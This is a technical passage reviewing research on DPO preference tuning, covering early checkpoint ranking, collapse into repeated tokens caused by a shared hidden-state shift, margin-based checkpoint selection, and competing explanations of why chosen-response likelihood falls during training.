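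### Judging text from a partly trained model

The last row of the table comes from running the benchmarks before training ended. Mahadik and colleagues saved checkpoints, or copies of the model, every 200 steps. After 600 of the 2,031 steps (about 30%), the ranking of configurations already resembled the final ranking, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4B model, the configuration leading at that point also finished first, whereas the best configuration from the 1.7B model gave nearly the worst result.

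The approach also worked with another preference dataset, UltraFeedback. About 30% of the way through training, chat rankings correlated with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85. But for the 1.7B model, the correlation was only 0.08 about 20% of the way through, before rising to 0.72 at the next checkpoint. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using early scores to narrow down the candidates, but advise against a universal stopping point.

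Each configuration was trained with only one seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. Some differences between similar configurations may therefore be due to chance, which would weaken any signal's correlation with the final scores. Early checkpoints have an advantage because they come from the same run as the final model and may be affected by the same chance effects. A correlation of 0.85 therefore probably overstates how well a short trial would predict a new run with a different seed.

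The benchmark results are also less certain for the smallest model. The main chat judge rated the configuration selected by validation loss as the worst, but its rankings of nine of the configurations had a correlation of only −0.27 with those of a second AI judge. At the other four sizes, the two judges' overall rankings had correlations of at least 0.90.

Mahadik and colleagues measured validation loss only once per run, after training, so their results apply to choosing between runs, not to deciding when to stop one. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some evidence on stopping, although it comes from supervised fine-tuning of tool-using agents. In three runs, evaluation loss reached its minimum near step 600 and then rose. One model also completed tasks most accurately at step 600, but the other two did best at step 1,396,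 the end of training.

### Near-perfect ranking and collapsed text

A model can also rank held-out responses almost perfectly while losing the ability to write. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) found this in experiments that mostly used a loss other than DPO's. Its main loss scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and trains the policy to put four responses in the right order. The data were 5,383 lists that rank responses to driving situations by how severe the physical consequences would be.

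After 504 training steps, Llama 2 7B gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists and ordered more than 94% of response pairs correctly. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the fragment "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models that Li and colleagues tested collapsed within six times this training budget, usually into repeating one token. Two instead cycled through forms of a single word, such as "crash".

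The cause is a shift in the final hidden state, $h_t$, the vector that the model passes to its output layer at each position in a text. The output layer has a vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score before softmax is the dot product $w_v \cdot h_t$. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of the trained and base models on the same responses and found that training had added roughly the same vector, $b$, at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. This changes each token's score by about $w_v \cdot b$ everywhere, so it can favour one token regardless of context.

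The shift barely affects the ranking because it lowers the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses together. When Li and colleagues added the shift to the base model, both likelihoods fell by 15 to 65 nats per token in the four collapsing runs they examined, while the gap between them changed by only 0.2 to 2.7. The loss depends on the gap, so it barely penalizes the shift.

Four interventions support the claim that the shift causes the collapse:

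- Li and colleagues split the change in hidden states into the shared shift and the remainder specific to each position. Adding only the shift to the base model put the collapse token first at nearly every position in rejected responses, which the remainder alone rarely did.
- They hid the shift from the part of the loss that handles rejected responses. In the main Llama 2 setting, training then produced no collapse.
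- They added the shift to an untrained copy of the base model, which collapsed on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length didn't have this effect.
- They subtracted half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores. The share of degenerate texts fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

In the last result, the repaired model continued text normally but did not show the intended behaviour of using the answer format from the training data, which the collapsed model had never learned to produce.

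### How far each loss pushes

A shared shift doesn't always lead to collapse. Suppose the base model's preferred token at some position leads the collapse token by $m$ nats, and the shift raises the collapse token by $g$ nats relative to the preferred token. If nothing else changes, the collapse token comes first once the ratio $g/m$, which Li and colleagues call the dose, exceeds one. Among 510 training snapshots, none with a median dose below one had the collapse token first at most positions.

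How high the dose climbs depends partly on how far the loss keeps pushing chosen and rejected responses apart. The gradient has nearly faded once the margin, after scaling by β, reaches 5, and Li and colleagues define a loss's demand as the log-probability gap per token at that point:

$$\text{demand} \approx \frac{5}{\beta} \;\text{ for per-token averages}, \qquad \text{demand} \approx \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|} \;\text{ for sums over } |y| \text{ tokens}$$

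Their per-token loss had a β of 0.12, which gives a demand of 42 nats per token. DPO sums over the whole response, so its demand is about 0.3 nats per token with a β of 0.1 and an average response of 182 tokens. SimPO, a popular variant that averages over tokens and requires a minimum margin, had a demand of 2.4 nats per token at the settings they used for base models.

Standard DPO did not collapse on UltraFeedback pairs. Only 3% of its texts were degenerate after the usual amount of training, and 1% after three times as much. The reference model doesn't explain this, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss still left 99% of texts degenerate. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's safety to its low demand. A much smaller β would raise that demand, so the result doesn't show that DPO is safe at every setting.

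SimPO's results fell in between. After the usual training, a Llama 2 7B model tuned with SimPO produced almost no repetitive text, but many of its responses had become strings of unrelated words, which software that counts repeated phrases did not flag. With all weights trainable and three times as much training, SimPO collapsed on both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

Most of these settings were run with a single seed. Li and colleagues repeated their two main collapsing settings with two more seeds each, and every repeat collapsed onto the same token as the original. They also predicted in writing that a Llama 2 run with all weights trainable would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

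### Held-out accuracy against an outside judge

Collapse is an extreme outcome, so Li and colleagues also compared pairwise accuracy with the quality of generated text across 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback. Each model wrote one response to each of 300 held-out prompts, and two public reward models compared it with the base model's response. Runs with higher held-out pairwise accuracy tended to win less often, with rank correlations of −0.78 under one reward model and −0.79 under the other.

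Accuracy in these runs ranged only from 0.63 to 0.76, against 0.60 for the base model, so no run was close to ranking the pairs perfectly. It was also measured without a reference model, and standard DPO doesn't directly optimise that kind of accuracy. The runs used different losses, which fell into two groups. Under the first reward model, all six runs with an accuracy of 0.66 or less won at least 52% of comparisons, while all eleven with 0.67 or more won at most 26%. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between gentle and aggressive training methods.

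A more useful comparison holds the method fixed and changes only the amount of training. The table below gives results before and after tripling the training budget, including runs on two other models. Win rates come from the first reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and compare each run with the model it started from.

| Loss and starting model | Held-out accuracy | Degenerate texts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
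| Per-token loss with reference model, Llama 2 7B | 0.68 → 0.71 | 99% → 99% | 26% → 17% |
| SimPO, small set of added weights, Llama 2 7B | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.7% → 28% | 7% → 6% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama 2 7B | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.7% → 80% | 10% → 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 30% → 86% | 13% → 3% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama 3 8B after SFT | 0.67 → 0.75 | 1.3% → 0% | 63% → 34% |
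| Standard DPO, Llama 2 7B | 0.63 → 0.64 | 3% → 1% | 68% → 66% |

More training raised accuracy and lowered the win rate in all six cases. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, including the two-point fall for DPO, which amounts to about six prompts. The Llama 3 run after SFT is the most worrying for ordinary practice because it used the SimPO developers' own checkpoint and recommended settings. Its win rate fell by almost half even though it showed no collapse or repetition and its ranking of held-out responses improved. However, the longer run made nine passes over the data, so it is better evidence about overtraining than about the recommended recipe. The judges were also reward models, which can make mistakes.

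### A warning signal from the hidden states

Li and colleagues propose monitoring the shared shift because it develops before the text fails. An engineer would run the current checkpoint and the starting model on the same responses, average the difference between their hidden states, and check which tokens that average favours. In seven of nine collapsing models with snapshots every 50 steps, the eventual collapse token was among the eight most favoured tokens before it took over, sometimes 1,200 steps earlier. Ranking accuracy had levelled off long before and gave no warning.

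Li and colleagues measured this signal only in completed runs, when they already knew which token would win. Nobody has shown how many false alarms it would cause in a live run. Llama 3.2 3B would probably have caused one, because its median dose reached 2.75 for an ordinary word fragment, yet its texts stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's. The signal can also miss damage. After the usual SimPO training on Llama 2, the dose for the tracked token was only 0.29, but the reward model preferred the base model's text on about nine prompts in ten.

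They also tried to prevent collapse during training. Their method hides the shift from the rejected side of the loss, penalises the shift's length or its effect on token scores, and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the best response. It prevented collapse in four base models, three of them at three times the usual budget, while pairwise accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.96. In a comparison on Llama 2, three methods that only constrained likelihoods still left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one token. At six times the usual budget, their method was less reliable on the two OLMo models they tested.

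### Choosing a checkpoint at the peak margin

Some researchers use the margin to decide which checkpoint to keep. Cha and Cho (2025) chose the DPO checkpoint with the largest margin in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, a study of whether to compress a model before or after preference tuning. They needed a rule that would avoid models that had become repetitive.

Cha and Cho ran DPO on-policy. In each of 2,000 rounds, the current model wrote 128 responses, which they grouped into 64 pairs. A separate target model labelled the more probable response in each pair as chosen. The margin on these new pairs rose at first and then fell sharply, as did pairwise accuracy. They attribute the fall to the model writing nearly the same sentence every time.

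The way the margin is calculated supports this explanation. If both responses in a pair are identical, they have the same implicit reward, so their margin is zero however far the policy has moved from the reference model. A falling margin on pairs newly sampled from the model can therefore indicate a loss of diversity. On a fixed dataset, the chosen and rejected responses stay different even if the model now writes the same sentence every time, so the margin can continue to rise.

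Choosing the checkpoint where the margin peaks is reasonable when the current policy writes the pairs, the labels are reliable, and the main danger is that responses become too similar. Cha and Cho's experiment met these conditions unusually well. The target model made no labelling errors relative to its own preferences, every text began with the prompt "The", and the tuned models had only 135 or 360 million parameters. With human labels and varied prompts, the margin could peak for other reasons, such as a change in the difficulty of the pairs.

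Cha and Cho didn't compare their chosen checkpoints with ones selected in other ways, so their results don't show that the peak gives the best model. Engineers who already have fresh samples can also measure diversity directly, such as by counting near-duplicates. For their PPO runs, Cha and Cho used the spread of rewards across samples, and chose a checkpoint that came before the spread dropped and had a high average reward.

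### What a flat, rising or saturated margin justifies

A margin that stays near zero on fixed pairs is a good reason to check the learning rate, the labels and the units of the log. The model may still have changed, however. In Li and colleagues' driving experiment, the shared shift by itself lowered the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses by about 65 nats per token but barely changed the average gap between them.

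A rising margin on held-out pairs shows that the model's separation of chosen from rejected responses extends beyond its training pairs. That justifies continuing to the next evaluation of generated text, but it doesn't establish that the text has improved or even changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports a DPO run whose margin reached 1.0 without any change in what the model wrote. A larger margin also doesn't identify the better of two runs. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) describes three DPO runs in detail. Of these, the run with the smallest margin improved the agent, while the run with the largest damaged skills the agent already had.

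Saturation can mean that the margin has levelled off, or that accuracy has levelled off while the margin continues to grow. If the margin has levelled off on the training pairs, further passes over them may add little, and stopping to compare checkpoints could save computing time. If only accuracy has levelled off, the continuing rise in the margin is weak evidence of progress. In Li and colleagues' driving runs, accuracy stopped improving within 300 to 500 steps, and the margin then grew to three or four times its size. No single limit on the margin was safe for every model, since one token began to take over at margins of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo 3 but at 44 to 59 in OLMo 2. An engineer who sees accuracy level off should therefore start sampling text from successive checkpoints, including those saved before the plateau.

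## Why the likelihood of chosen responses falls in DPO

Model A in the earlier worked example reached a margin of 5 while its chosen response lost 30 nats of log-likelihood. In real DPO runs, too, the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses often ends below its starting value even though the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern likelihood displacement. The loss equally allows the chosen response to become more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training so often lowers the likelihood of both.

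Researchers haven't settled on one cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists five candidates: similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, the SFT stage before DPO, limited model capacity, interference between training examples, and a "squeezing effect" from the softmax function. Several of these describe the same calculation at different levels of detail.

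### Average drift from the reference model

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a follow-up to the original DPO paper, argues that engineers should expect the fall. Take responses that the reference model itself writes, and average their implicit rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

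A KL divergence can't be negative, so this average starts at zero and drops below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. (This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the one in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's.)

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The log-probability of the first response rises by 0.18 nats and that of the third falls by 0.69. Weighted by the reference probabilities, these changes are +0.09 and −0.14, so the average log-probability falls by about 0.05 even though the most likely response became more likely.

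The argument about responses in general extends to chosen responses because the reference model is commonly fine-tuned on them before DPO. If this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model's responses follow the same distribution as the chosen ones, the average reward of the chosen responses has to fall too. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* reports a test with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. With SFT, the chosen and rejected rewards both declined during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

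That fits the argument, but the identity only partly explains the fall. It holds for any change to the policy, including random noise in the weights, and it doesn't imply that the fall will be large. It also constrains chosen responses only as far as they resemble ordinary samples from the reference model. If that model wrote both responses in every pair, the chosen and rejected responses in fresh pairs are together a fair sample of its output, and the identity constrains only their combined average. The average chosen reward then equals half the margin minus β times the KL divergence. If the margin were 5 and β times the KL divergence were 1, the average chosen reward would be +1.5, so the chosen responses could gain likelihood while the combined average fell.

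### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, look at a single training step instead of the average over a run. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights, and $g_l$ for the gradient of the rejected one. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, by an amount $C$ that combines the learning rate, β and the sigmoid factor. For a small step, the change in a log-likelihood is the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

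$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much raising the log-likelihood of one response would also raise that of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement". Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, the dot product is 5, and $C$ is 1. The chosen log-likelihood changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, so the margin between them rises by 3 even though both fall.

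If the norms are the other way round, the chosen response gains 4, the rejected one gains 1, and the margin again rises by 3. The margin can't shrink to first order, because its change is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. What happens to each response depends on where the dot product lies:

| Dot product | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than the chosen squared norm only | Falls | Falls |
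| Larger than the rejected squared norm only | Rises | Rises |

Yuan and colleagues often found that the log-likelihood gradient had a larger norm for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which makes the two log-likelihoods more likely to fall together than to rise together. On Reddit summaries, they saw both trend downwards in a Llama 3 8B run, but upwards in a Mistral 7B run.

The dot product tends to be large when two responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues analysed a pair of responses that differ in one token in the middle. Tokens before the difference have identical contexts, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. Where the responses differ, the chosen token becomes more likely. The tokens after that are the same in both responses but have slightly different contexts, and training pushes them up in the chosen context and down in the rejected one. If the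 model was already more confident of these tokens in the chosen context, the downward push is stronger, and when it carries over to the chosen context, it lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. The total fall is therefore larger when the shared ending is longer.

They tested this by training the small GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen log-likelihood rose when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two sentiment words pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words were almost parallel.

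However, although the account ranked the three settings in this experiment correctly, it got the direction wrong in two of them. In both suffix settings, the measured dot product was still below the chosen squared norm, so the numerical condition predicted that the chosen likelihood would rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give the chosen gradient more weight. In the worked example, giving it between 1.25 and 1.8 times the weight of the rejected gradient would raise the chosen response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's. Methods that add an SFT term for the chosen response increase its weight, and they consistently raised its likelihood in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a roughly flat chosen reward under a loss with such a term,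 but includes no comparison run without it.

### Similar hidden states

Shared words are easy to count, but Razin and colleagues found that they are a poor guide to which pairs lose likelihood. Their analysis looks at the model's final hidden states instead. Let $h_k$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of a response, and let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

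$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen likelihood. The score's formula is the entanglement formula for the chosen response with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients.

The resemblance follows from how the output layer works. If only that layer were trainable, the dot product of the two gradients would be

$$g_w \cdot g_l = \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'}\; h_k \cdot h'_{k'}$$

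where $h'_{k'}$ is a hidden state of the rejected response. The coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions and lies between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set all of them to one. The result needs only one pass of the data through the model, with no gradients.

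To validate the score, they computed it for every pair in a dataset and picked five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They then ran DPO separately on each subset. For every model, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the chosen likelihood fell. It fell a lot on high-scoring subsets and rose somewhat on low-scoring ones. The pattern held for OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on both UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm.

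They repeated the procedure with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, because earlier work had blamed displacement on pairs with a small edit distance. Neither edit distance nor the dot product of the two responses' final hidden states predicted the falls. The chosen likelihood nearly always rose on subsets ranked by either measure, whatever the percentile.

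Part of the CHES score's success may come from response length. More than 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. If they were all about equal to $a$, a pair with $n$ chosen tokens and $m$ rejected tokens would have a CHES score of about $a\,n(m-n)$. The score would be about $+2{,}500a$ for a chosen response of 50 tokens and a rejected one of 100, and about $-5{,}000a$ with the lengths swapped. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. Comparing the CHES score with length difference alone would show how much the hidden states add.

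Displacement also occurs when neither shared words nor length can be the cause. Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers. With "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one, Llama 3 8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report. Similar falls occurred in base models without SFT, so SFT on the chosen responses can't be necessary for displacement, although starting at 0.99 left "Yes" almost no room to rise.

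Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite for one-token answers because it assumes that the hidden state is fixed and only the output layer is trained, whereas Razin and colleagues let the hidden state move too. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for the chosen token, (1, −1) for the rejected one and (1, 2) for a third. The step that best separates the chosen and rejected tokens moves the hidden state along the difference of their vectors, (0, 1). Moving it one unit leaves the chosen score unchanged, lowers the rejected score by 1 and raises the third by 2. The margin grows, but the chosen token loses probability if the third token starts out with more than half the rejected token's probability.

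### The squeezing effect

A chosen response can also lose likelihood because training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response that was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. It occurs because softmax makes each token's probability depend on the logits of all tokens.

Lowering a rejected token's log-probability by gradient steps doesn't just reduce that token's score. It also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable token gets the biggest increase. The table shows one step of size 1 in two situations, with the push on the chosen token left out:

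| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Improbable rejected token** | | |
| Leading token | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Chosen token | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Another token | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| **Probable rejected token** | | |
| Rejected token | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chosen token | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Another token | 0.10 | 0.13 |

When the rejected token was improbable, it had little probability to lose, and the most likely token gained at the expense of the others, an effect called squeezing. When the rejected token was the most likely one, the other tokens shared the probability it lost. For a small step, a token other than the rejected one loses probability if its own probability plus the rejected token's is less than the sum of all the squared probabilities. Squeezing therefore needs a peaked distribution and an unlikely rejected response.

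If this explanation is right, displacement should be greater when another model or a person wrote the rejected responses, since the policy may assign them low probability from the start. It should also grow as training lowers the probability of rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland accordingly describe the problem as a result of running off-policy DPO for too long. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's 2025 thesis, breaks the influence of one training example on another into the similarity between them, the model's prediction error, and the effect of normalising probabilities. The last two produce squeezing when training pushes a response's probability down.

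The table leaves out the chosen term. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same context, their effects on all the other tokens' scores cancel. In a full response, the contexts differ after the first different token, so nothing cancels the downward push on later rejected tokens. Squeezing explains how that push redistributes probability, but it explains the fall in the chosen response's likelihood only if the two responses' contexts are similar enough for the effects to carry over.

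Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same process through curvature, which measures how quickly a gradient changes along a direction. They use Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, a classifier with fixed input features, and split the prediction error into independent components. Each step multiplies a component with curvature $\lambda$ by approximately

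$$1 - s\lambda$$

where $s$ is the effective step size. Ordinary training has a positive $s$, so errors shrink, and they shrink fastest where curvature is high. The push against a rejected response acts like a negative $s$. With $s = -0.5$, a component with a curvature of 0.4 grows by 20% per step and one with a curvature of 0.02 grows by 1%. If the curvatures stayed constant, the first would be about six times its original size after ten steps and the second only 10% larger.

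Luo and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation to counter this growth. The method computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, which takes curvature into account. In GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, it raised the likelihood of the chosen response, slowed the fall in likelihood of the rejected one, and stopped the model's most confident response from becoming more likely. This supports the curvature explanation, but the method changes every update, so it could also work for other reasons.

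*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) intervened more directly, by removing most of the push against a rejected response only when that response is already improbable. The method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate that depends on the average probability of its tokens. At the main settings, the gate is 0.99 when that average is 0.20 and 0.02 when the average is 0.02. In Pythia 410M, standard DPO on Anthropic's preference data reduced the chosen log-likelihood by 11.9 and the rejected one by 26.35, while the log-likelihood of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85. With the gate, the chosen log-likelihood rose by 1.17, and the gap between the two responses grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45.

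The result shows that downward pressure on improbable responses caused the fall in this model. It doesn't establish that softmax is the reason, because weakening the rejected term also reduces entanglement. As a side effect, the gate keeps the effective margin small, so the chosen response receives a strong learning signal for longer.

Other experiments reproduce the pattern without isolating its cause. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked variants of 500 training responses. DPO reduced the model's confidence in all of them, most sharply in the rejected ones, and shifted probability to the model's most confident output. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that process images and text to "easy" rejected responses, whose gradients stay disproportionately large even when the loss is small.

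In an image-and-text run in *ACPO* (2026), the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined, which is also what we would expect if rejected responses become a problem only once they are improbable. But it was still about +2 at the end, against −25 for the rejected responses. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so this wasn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. An engineer who sees the chosen reward falling should check whether it has fallen below zero.

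### What the labels and the KL penalty allow

The labels could also cause a response to lose likelihood. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive when this happens by comparing a response's true probability of beating the responses it is paired with in the data to the probability implied by the model's current implicit rewards. A gradient step raises the response's likelihood if the true probability is higher and lowers it if the implied probability is higher.

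Suppose a response won one of its two comparisons, but the model's current rewards imply a 70% win rate. The condition predicts that the response's likelihood will fall, correcting the overestimate. But a typical chosen response appears in only one pair and wins it. Its win rate in the data is 100%, and the model-implied rate is always lower, so the condition predicts that its likelihood will rise at every step.

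With one pair and one gradient step, Kim and colleagues found that the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other responses barely changed, as the theorem predicts. With many pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. The theorem ignores how updating one response affects another, which amounts to setting the dot products in the entanglement formula to zero. The labels alone would not make an ordinary chosen response less likely, so the theorem must fail on larger datasets because of how responses influence one another. Kim and colleagues attribute this influence to semantic correlations between responses.

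The KL penalty might seem to prevent large falls, but DPO's version of it is too weak. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss also fits a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If $t$ is the ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability, its share of the penalty is proportional to

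$$f(t) = t \log t$$

The term $t \log t$ is zero at $t = 1$ and reaches its minimum of about −0.37 at $t = 1/e$ (about 0.37). The sum of such terms over every possible response can't be negative, because the probabilities have to sum to one. When the sum includes only two responses, the penalty can reward lowering the probability of both.

If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as either member of the pair, the best policy for this restricted objective therefore cuts both to at most 37% of their reference probabilities. The fall is larger for a response with a lower reward:

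$$\text{fall in nats} = 1 + \frac{r_{\text{best outside}} - r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the log-likelihood of a response that scores 1 below the best response outside the dataset would fall by 11 nats. The usual RLHF optimum also fits the DPO loss, so the result shows that the loss permits a large fall, but not that training will produce one.

Pipano and colleagues also tracked individual responses while running DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs, or passes over the data, with about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Among the chosen responses that had lost likelihood after the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. The average likelihood alone would not show this persistence, because an average can also fall when a few responses drop sharply or when different responses fall at different times.

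The decline often didn't persist with the much smaller Qwen2 0.5B on UltraFeedback. Of the responses that fell in the first epoch, 93.72% fell again in the second, but only 35.57% fell in all four. Both the model and the dataset differed from the Llama run, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. The Llama run's very low β of 0.01 probably helped its decline last, because the gradient fades more slowly when β is low.

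Pipano and colleagues then replaced $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, whose minimum is at $t = 1$. The new loss pulls a response back more strongly as its likelihood falls. The share of responses whose likelihood kept falling dropped to 4.21% for Llama and 1.64% for Qwen. Chosen responses still lost likelihood on average, but much less than before.

### Where the explanations agree and what would separate them

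The entanglement, CHES and squeezing explanations all predict that the chosen response's likelihood falls when the rejected response's update affects it more than the chosen response's own update does. Entanglement attributes this effect to shared words, CHES to hidden states that point in similar directions, and squeezing to a peaked distribution that raises only the leading token. These sources can operate together, and the output-layer formula contains all three. Its coefficients depend on the tokens and the predicted probabilities, and its remaining factors depend on the hidden states.

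An engineer could measure how much the coefficients and the hidden-state products each contribute to the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. For each pair, they would compute the full dot product, then recompute it with a constant in place of the coefficients, as CHES does, and again with a constant in place of the hidden-state products. If only the first of these replacements still predicts the fall, hidden-state similarity is the main source. The formula covers only the output layer, so the engineer would also need to check the result against gradients from the whole network.

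Squeezing also predicts how responses outside the pair will change. Training with the rejected term alone should raise the probability of the model's most likely response and lower that of most others, and the effect should be weaker when the rejected response starts out probable. A researcher could test this with rejected responses that are equally similar to the chosen one but differ in likelihood. Entanglement alone does not predict which outside response should gain probability.

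Average drift needs a different comparison, because its identity holds whichever mechanism moves the policy. A researcher could sample fresh responses from the reference model, without selecting them for quality, and track their average log-likelihood alongside that of held-out chosen responses. If both averages fell by the same amount, drift would account for the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood. Any further fall for the chosen responses would need another explanation. Repeating the comparison without SFT on the chosen responses would show how much of the fall depends on that stage.

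The results for a single prompt also need reconciling. Kim and colleagues saw the likelihood of the chosen response rise after one step on one pair, while Razin and colleagues saw the likelihood of one-token answers collapse over a longer run. Training on one pair for many steps, then adding other pairs a few at a time, would show whether the fall begins within the pair or comes from the other pairs. Filtering out pairs with similar responses can help if the fall begins within the pair, but it may not reduce interference between different prompts.

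## When a fall in chosen likelihood does harm

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so whatever the chosen and rejected responses lose during training, other responses gain. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and DPO changes their probabilities as follows:

| Response | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.001 | −0.299 |
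| Other | 0.40 | 0.899 | +0.499 |

The chosen response started out as likely as the rejected one and is now 100 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin has risen from 0 to 0.46 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.489. None of these numbers depends on the content of the other response.

If the other response is a paraphrase of the chosen one, the model's chance of answering well has risen from 70% to 99.9%. If the other response is as bad as the rejected one, that chance has fallen from 30% to 10%. A real prompt has a vast number of other responses of mixed quality. If their probabilities all rise in the same proportion, the change in the table is an improvement when more than about 40% of their combined probability is on responses as good as the chosen one.

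### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as preferable as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much less preferable, for example because they mean the opposite.

Both kinds occurred in the one-token experiments from the previous section. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Razin and colleagues recorded which tokens gained probability over 100 steps of DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

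| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
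| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall was in the probability Llama gave to "Yes". It was harmless because, by the end of training, most of the probability was on lower-case forms of the same word. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing.

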